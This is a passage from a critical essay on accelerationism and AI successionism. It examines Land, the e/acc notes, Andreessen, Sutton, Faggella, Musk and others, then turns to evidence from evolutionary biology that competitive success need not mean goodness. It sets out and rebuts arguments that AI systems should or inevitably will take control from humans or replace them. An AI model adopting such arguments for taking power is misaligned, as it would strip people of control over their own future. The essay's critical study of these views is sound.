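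Pollack finds the second step plausible but draws a different conclusion from it. If nature contains no higher purpose, he says, he may choose whatever goals he likes, and he might choose the health and happiness of human societies. Land calls such concerns "monkey business", and Pollack replies that he is "with the monkeys". Pollack hopes for a purpose beyond nature, but his reply doesn't depend on one, because a universe without purpose gives no reason to value intelligence over kindness.

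Land also tried to show that anyone who thinks at all is already committed to his position. Rationalist writers had imagined offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he opposes killing. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but it may also alter his values in ways he cannot foresee without taking it. Land says Gandhi must either take the pill or admit that he trusts something more than intelligence. He also says Gandhi could not defend refusing it without relying on thought.

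But Gandhi could also take a quarter of the pill, or talk to someone who has already taken one. And using thought to defend a value doesn't make thought the highest value, just as driving to see friends doesn't mean caring more about driving than about the friends. Reza Negarestani, a philosopher with his own theory of reason, complains in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025) about positions set up so that no reasons can count against them. The pill argument is a fair example, because every objection to it is treated as a concession.

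A post from April 2026, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, restates Land's thesis more carefully. It concedes that pure reason cannot force a mind to adopt any goal, but argues that among agents that persist, improve themselves and compete in rich environments, goals that run through intelligence have a "systematic Darwinian advantage". It adds that there is "no guarantee of human compatibility". The argument could well be correct and would be worth knowing, but it gives nobody a reason to welcome the outcome. It also applies only where such agents compete, and people still have some say in whether to create that competition.

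### From physics to advice in the e/acc notes

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts online as Beff Jezos, and a pseudonymous writer called Bayeslord set out the thinking behind e/acc in July 2022, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. The notes are a string of short points, and the main chain of argument goes as follows:

1. *Description.* When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. The notes take this from the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation".
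2. *Description.* Things that copy themselves use up free energy faster, so the universe favours good replicators. Evolution is a special case of the first step.
3. *Description.* Intelligence is a faster form of the same adaptation, and consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold of scale.
4. *Description, with a judgement inside it.* Firms and states are "meta-organisms" made up of many people. Under capitalism they compete, and resources typically go to the ones that are useful to civilization.
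5. *Description, with a judgement inside it.* Varied competitors in a market find and use opportunities better than central controllers do. The notes cite a theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher, on which average fitness rises faster the more fitness varies.
6. *Advice.* People should therefore speed the process up, stop governments from over-regulating it and help intelligence move into non-biological bodies.

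Even if the science in the first five steps is right, the sixth does not follow, because none of the others states that what the universe favours is good. In place of that premise, the authors use the phrase "will of the universe" (the quotation marks are theirs). A being with a will might have some claim on our obedience, but a statistical tendency has none, just as iron's tendency to rust gives us no reason to leave bridges unpainted.

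The word "utility" also obscures the gap. In some of the notes it means energy or resources that a system can extract, and in others it seems to mean benefit to civilization. A dye factory that poisons a river may extract a great deal while benefiting hardly anyone downstream, and resources will still flow to it if its customers live elsewhere.

A reader commenting under the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil. Verdon and Bayeslord could answer that they don't endorse every natural process. They want larger and smarter civilizations, and a dead patient contributes nothing to those. But this answer makes the growth of civilization the standard and uses physics only to predict what will grow. They would then need to argue for that standard, as Spencer argued for happiness.

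The notes also assume that the competition will continue. They recommend variety because it keeps civilization adaptable, and they express the hope that rival online states would converge on "several viable models". Yet competition can destroy variety. If two replicators start out equal, and one grows by 12% a year and the other by 10%, the faster one has about 86% of the total after a century and more than 99% after three centuries. One winner need not take nearly everything, because new variants may appear and different environments may favour different types. But if one does, anyone who values variety has a reason to intervene, and the notes treat intervention as the main threat to variety.

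### If it is coming anyway, why push?

The notes say that the universe "exponentially favors" futures with more energy capture, but they also urge readers to work for such futures. That work is unnecessary if the outcome is certain. If the work can make a difference, resistance might too, and the argument then needs a reason why people shouldn't resist.

Verdon and Bayeslord evidently believe the second. They say that over-regulation "slows down progress" and that a static civilization would lose to an adaptive one over "sufficiently long timescales". So they describe a tendency that people can delay, perhaps for a long time. Delay matters a great deal to the people living through it, since for a woman of sixty, putting off an upheaval for thirty years is about as good as preventing it.

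Land avoids part of this problem because he gives less advice. In his introduction to accelerationism, he imagines people finally saying that something must be done, and accelerationism laughing at them for being late. But he ran into the same difficulty when he told Sobchak to cooperate instead of resisting, because if nobody can affect the process, cooperating achieves no more than resisting. *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023), a sympathetic essay in Palladium, calls Land the sharpest accelerationist thinker but still seeks a moral framework that "doesn't abandon our own agency".

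A better version of the futility argument doesn't depend on physics. If one company stops building a dangerous machine and its rivals carry on, the company loses its business and the machine gets built anyway. This may be true, and it is a serious reason for a company to hesitate before stopping alone. But it doesn't show that stopping would fail if all the companies did it together, and it supports an agreement to stop at least as much as it supports a race.

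### Would minds without experience lose?

Many people who would accept machines inheriting the future would object if those machines felt nothing. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for a being that behaves intelligently but has no experiences. The notes say there is no need to worry about creating zombies, because they would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" against conscious minds.

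Selection acts on what a thing does and how much energy it uses. Consciousness therefore helps in a competition only if it makes a mind do something better or with less energy. If a zombie, which has no conscious experience, could do the same work with the same energy, it would have no disadvantage. If experience used energy without improving the work, the zombie would win. The notes contain no evidence about which is the case.

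Verdon and Bayeslord might appeal instead to their third step, that consciousness appears when intelligence becomes great enough. On that view, a highly intelligent zombie could not exist, so competition would have no such zombies to eliminate. This theory of consciousness does not rely on evolution, and they posit it in the notes without arguing for it.

The best evidence that consciousness gives an advantage comes from animals. It evolved in at least one lineage and has lasted, which suggests that it does something useful in brains. But engineers don't have to get the same result in the same way, just as they didn't need feathers to build aeroplanes that fly faster than birds.

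The promise that zombies will lose is reassuring only if it would be bad for them to win. Verdon and Bayeslord write of carrying "the light of consciousness/intelligence" to the stars, as if the two were the same thing. But if intelligent machines without consciousness captured more energy than conscious beings, people who followed the will of the universe would have to side with the machines. A reader unwilling to do that is already judging the competition by whether anyone is there to enjoy the result.

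### Species that might have objected

The notes also argue for letting machines succeed us. If every species in our ancestry had been afraid of "evolutionary forks from itself", they say, human intelligence and civilization would never have existed. We are glad our ancestors did not block us, so by this argument we should not block whatever comes next.

When one lineage splits into two, both can survive, so a split is a poor model for replacement. Our last common ancestor with chimpanzees, for example, has both human and chimpanzee descendants alive today. Gradual evolution from one species into another is also a poor model, because each generation raises its own children and nobody is displaced. The extinction of the Neanderthals is a closer comparison for people who fear replacement by AI. Some Neanderthal genes survive in us, but if the Neanderthals had understood what was happening, they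 would still have had good reason to object to dying out.

Being glad of a result does not justify what led to it. A woman whose grandparents met in a refugee camp can be glad to be alive and still think the war that drove them there was a crime. Without the war she would not exist, but she would not be there to regret it, and other people's grandchildren would exist instead.

The argument also supports successors of every kind. Spencer's parasites descend from more complex animals, and a tapeworm able to reason could use the same argument to justify its ancestors giving way to it. To exclude the tapeworm, one has to welcome successors only when they are better, and then define "better". The argument still supports the modest claim that a species that refused all change forever would probably miss something valuable. That is a reason to stay open to some successors after examining what they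 would be like. Writers such as Richard Sutton and Daniel Faggella have tried to say which successors would deserve that openness.

The notes compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the sun goes round the earth. But that belief was a mistake about where things are, and astronomers corrected it with observations. A mother who wants her children to live is not making a claim about their place in the universe, so no such observation could correct her.

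### Andreessen and the benefits to people

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, lists Beff Jezos, Bayeslord, Land and Hayek among the "patron saints" of his outlook. He borrows Land's idea of a "techno-capital machine" in which markets and technology feed each other, but reverses Land's conclusion. He writes that the machine "may be the most pro-human thing there is" because it "serves us".

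Vincent Lê argues in *The No-Human Future* (2026) that people who expect technology to lift humanity close to paradise have misunderstood accelerationism. He is right if accelerationism means what Land meant. But Andreessen doesn't have to agree with Land, and his departure from Land is the best thing about his argument. Andreessen judges growth by whether people live longer and can afford more of what they need, which readers can check.

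He mainly makes the indicator claim, treating success in a market as a sign of benefit to people, which is his standard. He supports it by observing that trade happens only if buyer and seller both gain, which also hints at the process claim. In a few places he sounds as if evolution were the standard. "We believe in competition, because we believe in evolution," he writes, and the next line bases the belief in evolution on a belief in life. The rest of the manifesto doesn't depend on those lines. When he says that the machine "makes natural selection work for us in the realm of ideas", the words "for us" show that he, like the plant breeder, is using competition for a purpose chosen beforehand.

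The case for dispersed trial and error is strong even if everyone involved is competent and well-meaning. Suppose there are ten plausible ways to make a cheap battery, each with a 10% chance of working. A ministry that picks one has a 10% chance of success. If ten firms each try a different one, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, and everyone else can then copy it. The firms also have the local knowledge that Hayek thought no planner could collect. A firm that backs the wrong battery runs out of money, while a ministry can keep funding its mistake for years.

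Growth has lifted more people out of poverty than anything else has. Two centuries ago most of the world's people lived in extreme poverty, and today roughly one in ten do. Sharing out the income of 1820 equally could not have done this, because there was too little of it. Much of the recent fall took place in China after the government let farmers and traders keep their profits, which fits Andreessen's remark that even a partial loosening of control raises incomes quickly. But the Chinese state kept control of the land and the big banks, so the example supports markets more clearly than an absence of regulation.

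Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces, while everyone else gets the rest. This is a good answer to the view that inventors get rich mainly at their customers' expense. But the estimate is an average, so a particular product can still do more harm than good.

The battery example depends on failures staying small. Suppose each of the ten attempts also carried a 1% chance of a disaster that struck everyone, including people who never wanted a battery. Together, the ten attempts would carry a risk of almost 10%. Trial and error depends on people learning from their errors, so it works much less well when one error ends the trials. The argument for competition in batteries therefore does not carry over to every technology, and people have to ask what the worst failure of each one would do.

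Andreessen's list of hostile ideas includes "existential risk", "risk management" and "trust and safety", and he writes that slowing AI at all will cause deaths that are "a form of murder". If AI would cure diseases, people will die because of delay, and opponents of AI should count those deaths. But anyone who counts deaths from delay also has to count deaths from haste. Andreessen cites vaccines as an achievement of technology, and people accept them partly because regulators require manufacturers to test them first.

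### Whether growth keeps needing people

Andreessen and Land describe much the same system, and part of their disagreement is factual. Growth has benefited ordinary people largely because it depended on them as workers and customers. Andreessen expects that to continue, while Land thinks capital will replace people as soon as better substitutes exist.

Andreessen relies on comparative advantage, David Ricardo's finding that even someone who is best at everything gains by trading with others. He says that in a properly free market this guarantees high employment at any level of technology. The finding shows that there can still be useful work for people, but not how much that work will pay. If a machine can do a clerk's job for a dollar an hour, no employer who can get the machine will pay the clerk much more than a dollar, so the clerk may have a job and still be unable to pay the rent. Andreessen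 replies that three hundred years of history show machines driving wages up, but throughout that time people had to run the machines.

Land's admirers talk about the other possibility quite cheerfully. According to The New Yorker, about a hundred people gathered for him at a San Francisco mansion in early 2026, during a visit paid for by the founder of a hedge fund where AI makes the trades. At the fund, Land had been especially impressed by an executive who was working hard to automate his own job. When the political writer Curtis Yarvin suggested at the mansion that people without jobs might one day sell their organs, Land replied that the robots would have no use for them.

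If Land is right about the facts, Andreessen has a reason to change sides, because a machine that no longer served people would fail his own test. He could also keep growth working for people by supporting taxes or shared ownership. He does say that profits and a welfare system are compatible, but he rejects a universal basic income because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals". Land does not require the process to serve people, so in his view no outcome for human beings could count against it.

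Later that evening the musician Grimes asked Land whether machines could serve human ends or would just eat the universe. She said she felt an urge to make it stop and to see more beauty. Land predicted that AI would persuade her that "technology eating the universe is more beautiful". Perhaps it will, but a machine that persuasive could presumably also talk her into the opposite view, so her change of mind would be evidence of its skill at persuasion and would not answer her question.

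## The view that AI should succeed humanity

Successionism is the view that AI systems may or should replace humans, either as the beings who control the future or as the beings whose experiences matter in it. Land doesn't care what the machines are like, and e/acc's founders say they have no particular loyalty to biology. Most other successionists do care what the machines are like, so they argue for succession differently.

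Two arguments for succession often appear together. The first is that more capable minds will prevail over less capable ones, so people should accept their rule. The second is that the successors would be wiser, more conscious or capable of richer experiences than humans, so a world of them would be better regardless of who would win. Only the first is an inference from fitness to goodness. Anyone who relies on it would have to accept whichever machines won, even the unfeeling ones that e/acc's founders expect to lose. The second argument could justify a handover to machines too gentle to win any fight.

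### Moravec and Sutton on machines as children

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave successionism its best-known image, that of machines as humanity's children, in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He predicted that machines would learn to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, and that human genes would then have lost an evolutionary race. He also described how a person might move their mind into a machine, so some of these machines could be former humans.

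That forecast is about competitive success, but Moravec was calm about it for a different reason. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, quotes him as saying that he is less alarmed than many because he considers the machines "our progeny", built in our image, and "ourselves in more potent form". Parents can be glad when a daughter outdoes them because she is their daughter and because of what she is like. Moravec's comfort therefore depends on the machines resembling us, and his forecast gives no assurance of that. A machine could outcompete us because it is very good at acquiring electricity, and still have little in common with us.

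The comparison with children also leaves out how inheritance works. Children usually inherit from parents who would have died anyway, and only from their own parents. AI systems built by one company might take over while everyone was still alive, and they would also take what belonged to people who had no part in building them.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), argued in a 2023 talk that succession is inevitable and that people should prepare for it instead of fearing it. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a fuller argument in September 2025, in the interview *Richard Sutton*:

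1. No government or organization speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around gain resources and power.
5. So power will pass to AI, or to humans whom AI has augmented.

This is an inevitability claim, and a milder one than Sutton's critics sometimes suggest, since augmented humans would count as successors. The first step is weaker than it looks, because governments that agreed on little else agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The fourth step doesn't describe human politics very well either, because the cleverest people in a country seldom run it. Sutton could reply that the gap in intelligence between AI and humans will be far larger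 than any gap between people, and he may be right.

None of the five steps implies that the outcome would be good, but Sutton thinks it would be. At an event described in the National University of Singapore's *Experience beats knowledge*, he called AI "the inevitable next step in the development of the universe" and expected it to be an "unalloyed good". He told Patel that the universe is passing from an age of replication to an age of design. People can have children without knowing how a brain works, he said, whereas we understand the minds we design and can therefore change them. This description fits today's large AI models poorly, since developers have to study them after training to find out what they have learned. Even if developers fully understood their models, they could change them for the worse as easily as for the better.

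Sutton also told Patel that people can choose whether to see the machines as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel answered that a Russian in the 1900s might have agreed that the tsar was governing badly and still wanted to know what kind of change was being proposed. Sutton accepted that people should try to give AI good values, as they do with children, and that change should be voluntary. This is a large concession, because change is voluntary only if people are able to refuse it.

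Some people accept the forecast without Sutton's enthusiasm. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who expected a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently. He said this was "not my preferred outcome", but he thought nobody could stop it any longer, and he was more afraid that everyone would die. He wasn't inferring that the winner would be better. His forecast, like e/acc's, may still depend on whether people like him keep building.

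### Faggella's worthy successor

In September 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on how to create a "worthy successor". By this he means an AI so capable and morally valuable that people would prefer that it, rather than humanity, determine the future. The journalist Sigal Samuel, who covered the event for Vox, said the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. When the former congressman Brad Carson said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing, Faggella called him brave and told him that most of the room disagreed.

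Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further and experience kinds of bliss that humans cannot imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? This is the argument from quality, and it doesn't depend on whether AI would outcompete humans. But people can't pass on their experiences the way a torch can light another and then go out without being missed. A woman's love for her son ends when she dies, even if a machine elsewhere begins to love something.

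Faggella has described his project as favouring slower AI progress, if anything, so that people can make sure they are going in the right direction. This separates him from the accelerationists and fits his argument. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good human future is worth 1, a future under a worthy successor 10, and a future under an unworthy one 0. If the first machine able to take over has a 20% chance of being worthy, handing over to it is worth 2 on average. If fifty years of research would raise that chance to 80%, waiting is worth 8, minus some allowance for what might go wrong in the meantime. Anyone who wants a successor for its qualities should therefore be willing to wait a long time for a worthy one.

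By the same calculation, if a worthy successor's future were worth a million times as much as ours, handing over to a machine would be better than keeping a good human future whenever the machine had more than a one-in-a-million chance of being worthy. Most people would conclude that something is wrong with the calculation. It treats everyone now alive as replaceable by whoever would produce more total value, and it relies on someone's guess about the value of experiences that no human has had.

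Faggella also needs a standard of worth. His is "potentia", which is roughly the whole range of powers that help living things persist, from limbs to language to consciousness. This brings him close to the argument from winning, because having more power to persist is nearly the same as being fitter. He partly avoids the problem by requiring that a worthy successor be conscious. One sympathetic reader thinks he is asking what kind of process should shape the future, and that his answer is a growing complexity of life that respects individual people. That standard would be much more attractive, but it would depend mostly on respect for individuals, who might well not want to be replaced.

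### Musk's "biological bootloader"

In August 2014, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, Elon Musk posted that he hoped "we're not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system. On 5 October 2026, Musk posted that propagating superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

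Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, collects some of the reactions to Musk's post. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, found it terrifying and thought Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk had finally torn off a mask. Dean Ball of OpenAI took him to mean that we are building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported more cautiously that he had recast his old warning but was still concerned about safety.

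Musk's words allow a weaker reading than Marcus's. Musk may have meant that if humanity turns out to be a bootloader, as he had feared, then seeding the stars with intelligence would at least be a success. He also didn't say that humans should disappear afterwards, and a computer keeps its bootloader for the next restart. Still, it was reasonable to find the post alarming, since Musk runs companies that build AI and robots and had described success without saying whether any people would be left.

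Musk has since explained himself in two interviews. The first was a conversation with his biographer Walter Isaacson on 20 October, which the business site Huxiu published in Chinese as *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026). In it Musk says that humans cannot expect to control an AI a million times smarter than they are. He expects such an AI to treat people as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without trying to rule them. He wants developers to give it curiosity and a concern for truth, so that it will find human civilization worth keeping.

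The other interview, for a Tablet magazine podcast on 1 December, dealt with the bootloader remark directly. In Huxiu's translation, *马斯克在《编码上帝》访谈中称人类或为超级AI启动程序* (2026), the interviewer asks whether the remark describes a tragedy or a law of nature. Musk replies that machine intelligence will eventually exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, but that humans shouldn't step aside because of this. He thinks they should stay on as a safety backstop, because people have proved hardy on earth and nobody knows yet how robust digital minds are.

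Musk therefore accepts the forecast in the argument from winning but rejects its conclusion. The backstop argument is a reason to keep people as a backup only while the machines might fail. But Musk also wants to keep humans because he is on their side. He says in the same interview that he likes the future in Iain Banks's Culture novels, where superintelligent machines look after people and help them flourish. He also recalls telling Google's co-founder Larry Page, at a birthday party in Napa Valley, that the future must contain humans and not only machine consciousness. By Musk's account, Page called him a "speciesist", and Musk asked Page which team he was on.

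Musk also describes humans as creators. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says 'Good Chance' Humans Are Made in God's Image* (2026) reports his remark that to Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, "we are the gods". He told the podcast that Tesla gave Optimus a human shape because that shape, especially the hands, is useful for so many tasks. Moravec took comfort from machines built in our image, but a robot with a human shape can still have terrible goals.

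### Control, experience and the plastic forest

The writer Rudolf Laine, a critic of successionism, distinguishes succession of control from succession of experience. In succession of control, humans no longer steer the future. In succession of experience, no humans or other living creatures are left to feel anything, and whatever value the world has lies in the experiences of AIs. The first could happen without the second. In the scenario "AI 2040", for example, which Torres criticizes, people willingly give power to trustworthy AIs and live on under their rule.

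Laine thinks some transfer of control could be reasonable, because AI officials, unlike human ones, might be provably incorruptible. He objects to the idea that people shouldn't judge or choose at all, even in their own lives. The argument from winning is mostly about control, whereas the argument from quality is often about experience and needs the further assumption that AIs can have experiences, which nobody has established.

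Laine's main example is a man walking through a forest he loves. A stranger offers to replace it with plastic plants and drones that would provide more greenness and more birdsong. The walker lists other things he values, such as the smell, the insects and the wind in the leaves, and the stranger promises more of each. Laine thinks the walker can sensibly refuse, because he can't list everything he values, and whatever he leaves out may disappear. Laine makes the same point about people who say complexity is what really matters. Nobody wants a universe of random strings of characters, yet on one mathematical definition such a string is as complex as anything of its length can be.

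Some of Laine's readers thought that choosing plastic had made his argument too easy. One described a better forest, with trees as big as redwoods that grow handholds for climbers, peaches and walnuts overhead, fireflies to see by at night, and no ticks or mosquitoes. This reader pointed out that most American forests are already the result of logging, so it would be odd to insist on keeping them exactly as they are. Another reader could not imagine why the walker objected and said the stranger was plainly right.

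The readers are correct that a better forest is possible, and minds better than ours are probably possible too. But the improved forest is better for the people who walk in it, who can climb the trees, eat the peaches and go home without bites. The reader who described it also wouldn't replace every forest with it, because variety has value. So the example supports adding new kinds of minds much more than removing the old ones. People also care what replaces them, which trees don't, as far as anyone knows.

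This also answers much of Page's charge of speciesism. Successionists often present their view as the next step after the movements against slavery and for women's rights and animal welfare, each of which extended moral concern to beings that others had ignored. If AIs can suffer, they have a good claim to be included. But people can extend concern to AIs without giving up concern for humans, just as men kept the vote when women gained it. One of Laine's readers raised a harder case, in which humans stay in charge and AIs suffer enormously as a result. That would be a powerful reason to protect AIs, share power with them or stop making them, and anyone who proposed that AI should replace humanity would first have to show that none of these could work.

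Laine says that people may defend their place in the universe without first proving that they deserve it. A reader objected that the founders of AI companies could use the same reasoning to defend their business plans, and that a powerful AI could use it to claim everything within its reach. If everyone simply pursues their own aims, the strongest will get their way, which is the outcome Laine wanted to avoid.

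Laine can answer that an equal right to one's own house gives nobody a right to the house next door. But the same reader noticed that people could lose power without anyone violating that right. Suppose every firm lawfully replaces its staff with AI, and every investor lawfully funds the firms that do. After some decades people might own very little and decide almost nothing, although every contract was voluntary. Anyone who accepts the process claim would have trouble objecting to that. Laine would need to argue that people have a claim to some say over the future even after fair bargains have left them without any. Most democracies already recognize such a claim when they give bankrupt people the same vote as everyone else.

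### Why the view spreads

Kulveit asks why people pass on successionism, leaving aside whether it is true. He thinks many AI developers are under strain because they know the arguments that AI could end in catastrophe and are building it anyway, yet want to think of themselves as good people. They have learned that technology usually makes life better, and they would like to be on the winning side of history. They may also be sad that machines could surpass everything they are proud of. The belief that AI is humanity's rightful heir relieves all of this, because it lets developers see a possible disaster as an achievement and themselves as its heroes.

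This account applies selection to the belief itself. Beliefs vary, people copy them from one another, and the more soothing ones may be copied more often, whether or not they are true. If Kulveit is right, successionism could become common in AI companies for reasons unrelated to its merits. Someone who consistently treated competitive success as evidence of goodness would have trouble seeing this as a problem.

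A commenter under Kulveit's essay complained that it is bad form to psychologize opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write almost the same essay about people who worry about AI safety, who also get to see themselves as heroes. Kulveit replied that he had overlapping concerns about the spread of beliefs in AI doom. The complaint is fair on the question of whether successionism is true, and Sidgwick made much the same point about moral beliefs in 1876. A widow may find it comforting to believe that her husband died without pain, and she may also be right. Kulveit's account should still make people in AI companies check the argument for successionism more carefully if they notice it comforts them.

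Kulveit gives some direct objections in an appendix. He writes that most people want their children to inherit the future, so anyone set on replacing humanity would mainly have to use force or trickery. He also thinks that humans could become much wiser, individually and together, and that a wiser humanity might one day choose some kind of handover. That would be a very different decision from leaving the outcome to competition.

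His best objection is that successionists often defend the claim that some form of succession might eventually be desirable, which is hard to rule out, but then act as if the form that will happen by default were good. The argument from quality can support the claim they defend, because some possible successors might be admirable. To justify how they act, they must also assume that the machines that win the competition will be the admirable ones, which is a separate question of fact.

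### What the word "successionism" leaves out

The philosopher Émile Torres (2026) thinks the debate has been too narrow. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* says the term "AI successionism" covers only people who want separate, newly built AIs to displace us, like "an invasive species let loose on an island". Many others in Silicon Valley reject that goal but hope to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Torres thinks this would also end the human species, and expects the two camps to argue increasingly over which kind of extinction is better.

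The distinction between transforming people and replacing them is useful, and even a single writer's view can include both. Moravec imagined both robots and uploaded people, and Sutton's forecast allows for augmented humans as well as AI. The distinction also matters to the argument from quality. A woman who chose to gradually become something wiser and happier might reasonably see the change as an improvement in her life, but her life would not improve if she died to make room for something wiser and happier that a company had built.

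Torres also separates people who want posthumans to replace us from people who want the two to coexist. But Torres calls coexistence "totally implausible", arguing that posthumans would find us useless and want the resources we use. Torres therefore includes the OpenAI chief Sam Altman and the Anthropic chief Dario Amodei among the "pro-extinctionists", while granting that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out. That is unfair to anyone who sincerely hopes for coexistence, because people can be wrong about whether it is possible without wanting humanity to die out.

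The prediction itself deserves serious consideration. Torres assumes that powerful beings do not keep anything they have no use for. People are a partial counterexample, since they pay for nature reserves and look after relatives who will never work again. But those relatives have legal rights, and chimpanzees, which have almost none, have lost much of their forest to farms and mines. People who want to live alongside more capable beings should therefore not rely on goodwill alone, but try to secure enforceable rights while they still have the power to insist on them.

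## What selection favours: theory and evidence from biology and markets

Taking success as a sign of goodness assumes that selection favours something people already value, such as welfare, cooperation or complexity. It often does, but only where the conditions of competition make valued behaviour advantageous. Under other conditions, selection can leave every member of a population worse off, and can even drive the population extinct.

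### Fisher's theorem

The British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published his "fundamental theorem of natural selection" in 1930, and people still cite it as proof that selection improves things. For organisms that copy themselves without sex, it takes a simple form:

change in mean fitness over one generation = variance in fitness ÷ mean fitness

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it is larger when the members of a population differ more. Suppose half of a population has a fitness of 1.0 and the other half 1.2. The mean is 1.1, and every member is 0.1 away from it, so the variance is 0.01. Dividing the variance by the mean gives about 0.009, so mean fitness rises from 1.100 to 1.109 in the next generation. Counting offspring gives the same answer. The fitter half grows to 54.5% of the population and the other half shrinks to 45.5%, which makes the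 new mean 1.109.

A variance can't be negative, so the formula never predicts a fall in mean fitness. But it covers only the change due to selection, with the environment held fixed. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) explains that Fisher split the total change in mean fitness into two parts. The first comes from some genes becoming more common while the average effect of each gene stays the same. The second covers everything that alters those effects, including changes that selection itself causes by altering which neighbours an organism has. In 1941 Fisher protested that he had never written about how mean fitness evolves, and wondered why his American rival Sewall Wright kept thinking he had.

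Fisher also had a fuller model of the total change in mean fitness. According to Grafen's *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (2020), Fisher's model included terms for crowding and for the deterioration of the environment, either of which can cancel the gains from selection. Baez's *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021) shows that the total change equals the variance in fitness only in special cases, such as when each type's fitness is constant. (Baez treats time as continuous, so the variance is not divided by mean fitness.) He concludes that variance in fitness may not cause progress, "but it does cause change".

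The theorem therefore gives limited support to the argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which cites it in favour of varied, unregulated markets. Selection also uses up the variation it works on. In the example, the population's mean fitness approaches 1.2. Once every member has that fitness, the variance is zero and improvement stops until a new variant appears.

### How selection can lower the average

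The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. These are one player's payoffs:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting pays more, but two defectors get 1 each when they could have had 3.

Suppose a large population plays this game in random pairs, and each player leaves as many copies as its payoff. If 90% are cooperators, a cooperator gets 3 in 90% of its games and 0 in the rest, an average of 2.7. A defector gets 5 in 90% of its games and 1 in the rest, an average of 4.6. The whole population averages 2.89.

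Because defectors leave more copies, the share of cooperators falls to 84% in the next generation. If the payoffs had stayed at 2.7 and 4.6, the mean would have risen to 3.00, exactly as Fisher's formula predicts. But there are now fewer cooperators to exploit. Cooperators average only 2.52 and defectors 4.36, and the mean falls to 2.82. The decline then speeds up:

| Generation | Share of cooperators | Mean fitness |
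|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.89 |
| 1 | 84% | 2.82 |
| 3 | 63% | 2.50 |
| 5 | 31% | 1.84 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 1.02 |

The mean falls to 1, about a third of its starting value. Defectors are fitter than cooperators in every generation, so anyone judging by relative success would approve of each step.

This result depends on the payoffs and on random pairing, and many real situations are different. But it still refutes the idea that selection must raise average fitness, let alone average happiness. Experiments are needed to find out how often living things get into such a trap.

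### Hens and quail

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes a breeding programme that began in 1982 with White Leghorn hens. Hens crowded into a cage often peck one another, sometimes to death, so a hen may do well partly by injuring her neighbours. Muir housed each cock's daughters together in one cage and either bred from the whole cage or rejected it. Each cage held nine birds, according to the review *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*.

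Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year, mainly because the hens lived about twice as long. Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation, which surprised Muir. For comparison, he kept unselected hens in single cages, where they couldn't peck each other. Their mortality was 9.1%, so the selected hens survived as well in shared cages as unselected hens did alone.

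Muir's comparison with an unselected flock doesn't show what would have happened if he had bred from the best individuals instead. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes an experiment on Japanese quail that came closer to testing this. Breeders restricted access to the feeder and selected two lines of quail for weight at six weeks. In one line they counted only the effect of a bird's genes on its own weight, and in the other they also counted the effect on its cage-mates. Over 23 rounds of selection, the line selected for both effects gained about half a gram per round. The line selected only for individual growth gained no weight, and more of its birds died. Its birds had inherited a greater capacity to grow, but they also held back their cage-mates' growth more, and the two changes cancelled out.

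These experiments are good evidence that the same species can become gentler or nastier depending on whether selection acts on individuals or groups. They don't show that selection in nature usually acts on groups. Muir measured survival and egg production, and a hen that survives a year in a crowded cage may still have a bad life. If the aim is a good life for hens, giving them more room is an obvious alternative to breeding them to tolerate crowding.

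### Bacteria that cheat themselves to death

*Myxococcus xanthus* is a soil bacterium that cooperates when it starves. Around 100,000 cells gather into a mound, where some turn into tough spores that can survive until conditions improve, while many of the others die. Some mutant strains fail to make the chemical signals this requires. On their own they produce few spores or none, but when mixed with normal cells they use those cells' signals and produce more than their share of the spores.

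Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer published an experiment on these cheats in 2003. According to their laboratory's summary, *MyxoEE-2*, they mixed each of three cheats with a cooperative strain, starting at 1% cheats. The mixtures went through five cycles of growth in a rich broth followed by five days of starvation on a plate. If a cheat had spread too far, there might be almost no cooperators left to signal when starvation began.

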